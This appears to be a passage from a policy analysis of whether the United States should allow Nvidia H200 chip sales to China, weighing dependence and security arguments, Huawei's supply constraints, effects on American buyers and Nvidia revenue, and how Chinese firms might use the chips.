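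There is also a security argument for loosening the controls. If Chinese AI runs on American chips, Washington can threaten to withhold the next generation. The investor Louis-Vincent Gave compares this to a drug dealer's strategy, saying Nvidia wants to "hook" China so that "we have power over them". Sales would also help fund American research. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has valued China's AI market at $50 billion.

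David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, defended the H200 decision on similar grounds. But within days he conceded the main objection when he said that China was rejecting the chips because it wanted semiconductor independence. Selling creates dependence only if the buyer allows it. Amodei said in January that "we cannot get the Chinese 'addicted' to American chips", and Beijing has limited imports of the H20, the RTX Pro 6000D and the H200.

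ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same behaviour, arguing that the American ban helped Beijing get Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. That is a fair point about blame, since Alibaba and ByteDance would now have to complain to their own government, but it doesn't show that selling would produce dependence.

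Chinese commentators are having a similar argument. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a "buy" camp that wants the best foreign chips because it thinks China will otherwise fall further behind in AI. Both this camp and Huang could be right if China gained better models in the next few years and lost some of its chip industry later. Whether that would be good for the United States overall depends on how much the next few years matter.

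The protected-market argument also depends on what limits Huawei's sales. In 2025 Huang said China was "right behind us" in chips. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, agreed that Chinese hardware was improving but pointed to major bottlenecks. Huawei sells every chip it can make, and memory supply limits its production. For now, H200s would therefore add to the supply of Huawei chips in China instead of replacing them. They could still push down Huawei's high prices, leaving it less money for research. Once Chinese memory makers catch up, losing customers would hurt Huawei more, which would strengthen Huang's argument. *Please Do Not Sell B30A Chips to China* counters that Beijing will make sure Huawei's chips sell out whatever Nvidia does.

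A more specific version of the software argument is that a complete ban on American chips might push Beijing to send scarce Ascend chips to companies like DeepSeek. DeepSeek's engineers could do far more to improve Huawei's software than a government office would. The Institute for Progress raises this possibility but argues that it is too late to prevent, because Beijing has already made DeepSeek work with Huawei.

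### Would American buyers lose chips?

Making H200s for China would reduce the supply of Blackwells if TSMC and the memory makers were already working at full capacity, because Hoppers and Blackwells need many of the same inputs. An H200 has one processor die and a B300 has two, so the dies for 879,000 H200s would use roughly the capacity needed for 440,000 B300s. The memory would be enough for nearly the same number. At 8 bits, those B300s would equal about 1.1 million H100s. If they would all otherwise have gone to American buyers, the American advantage would fall to 3.6 times instead of 3.9.

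Selling to China would leave American buyers with fewer chips only if Nvidia can already sell everything it makes. In that case, a chip sold to China displaces one sold to somebody else, and Nvidia earns little extra. If Nvidia has spare capacity, the Chinese sales add revenue and American buyers lose nothing. Neither supporters nor opponents of the sales can therefore claim both that Nvidia needs the Chinese revenue and that it is turning away American customers.

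Nvidia's extra revenue from China would be modest either way. China's 2% share of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2026 implies total revenue of about $120 billion for the quarter. At that rate, the whole $50 billion Chinese market would add only about a tenth to annual revenue, and a company of that size is not short of money for research.

### Who would use the chips?

Most of the extra chips would probably be used to run models for customers in China. Companies such as Alibaba already struggle to meet demand, and the H200's fast memory suits that work. At the rate assumed earlier for V4-Pro, 879,000 H200s could run about 22 million agents nonstop. Beijing prefers that companies use H200s only for training, and more of the chips would go to training if it enforced that preference.

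A few large buyers could then train much bigger models. Tencent could use the 150,000 chips covered by its licence to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 20 days, if it could connect them all in one place. That is about five times the computing used to train the largest Chinese model known as of October 2026. Smaller developers would benefit mainly by running more experiments.

Chinese cloud companies might also sell computing power abroad. The Institute for Progress treats this as a worst case, in which China imports more Hoppers than it needs at home and its cloud companies take foreign customers from American ones. H200 servers are so expensive in China that such a surplus is a long way off. Foreign sales could matter sooner for Chinese models than for computing power in general. If Beijing stops developers from publishing the weights of their best models, each H200 in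 China will help Chinese companies serve those models to more foreign customers.
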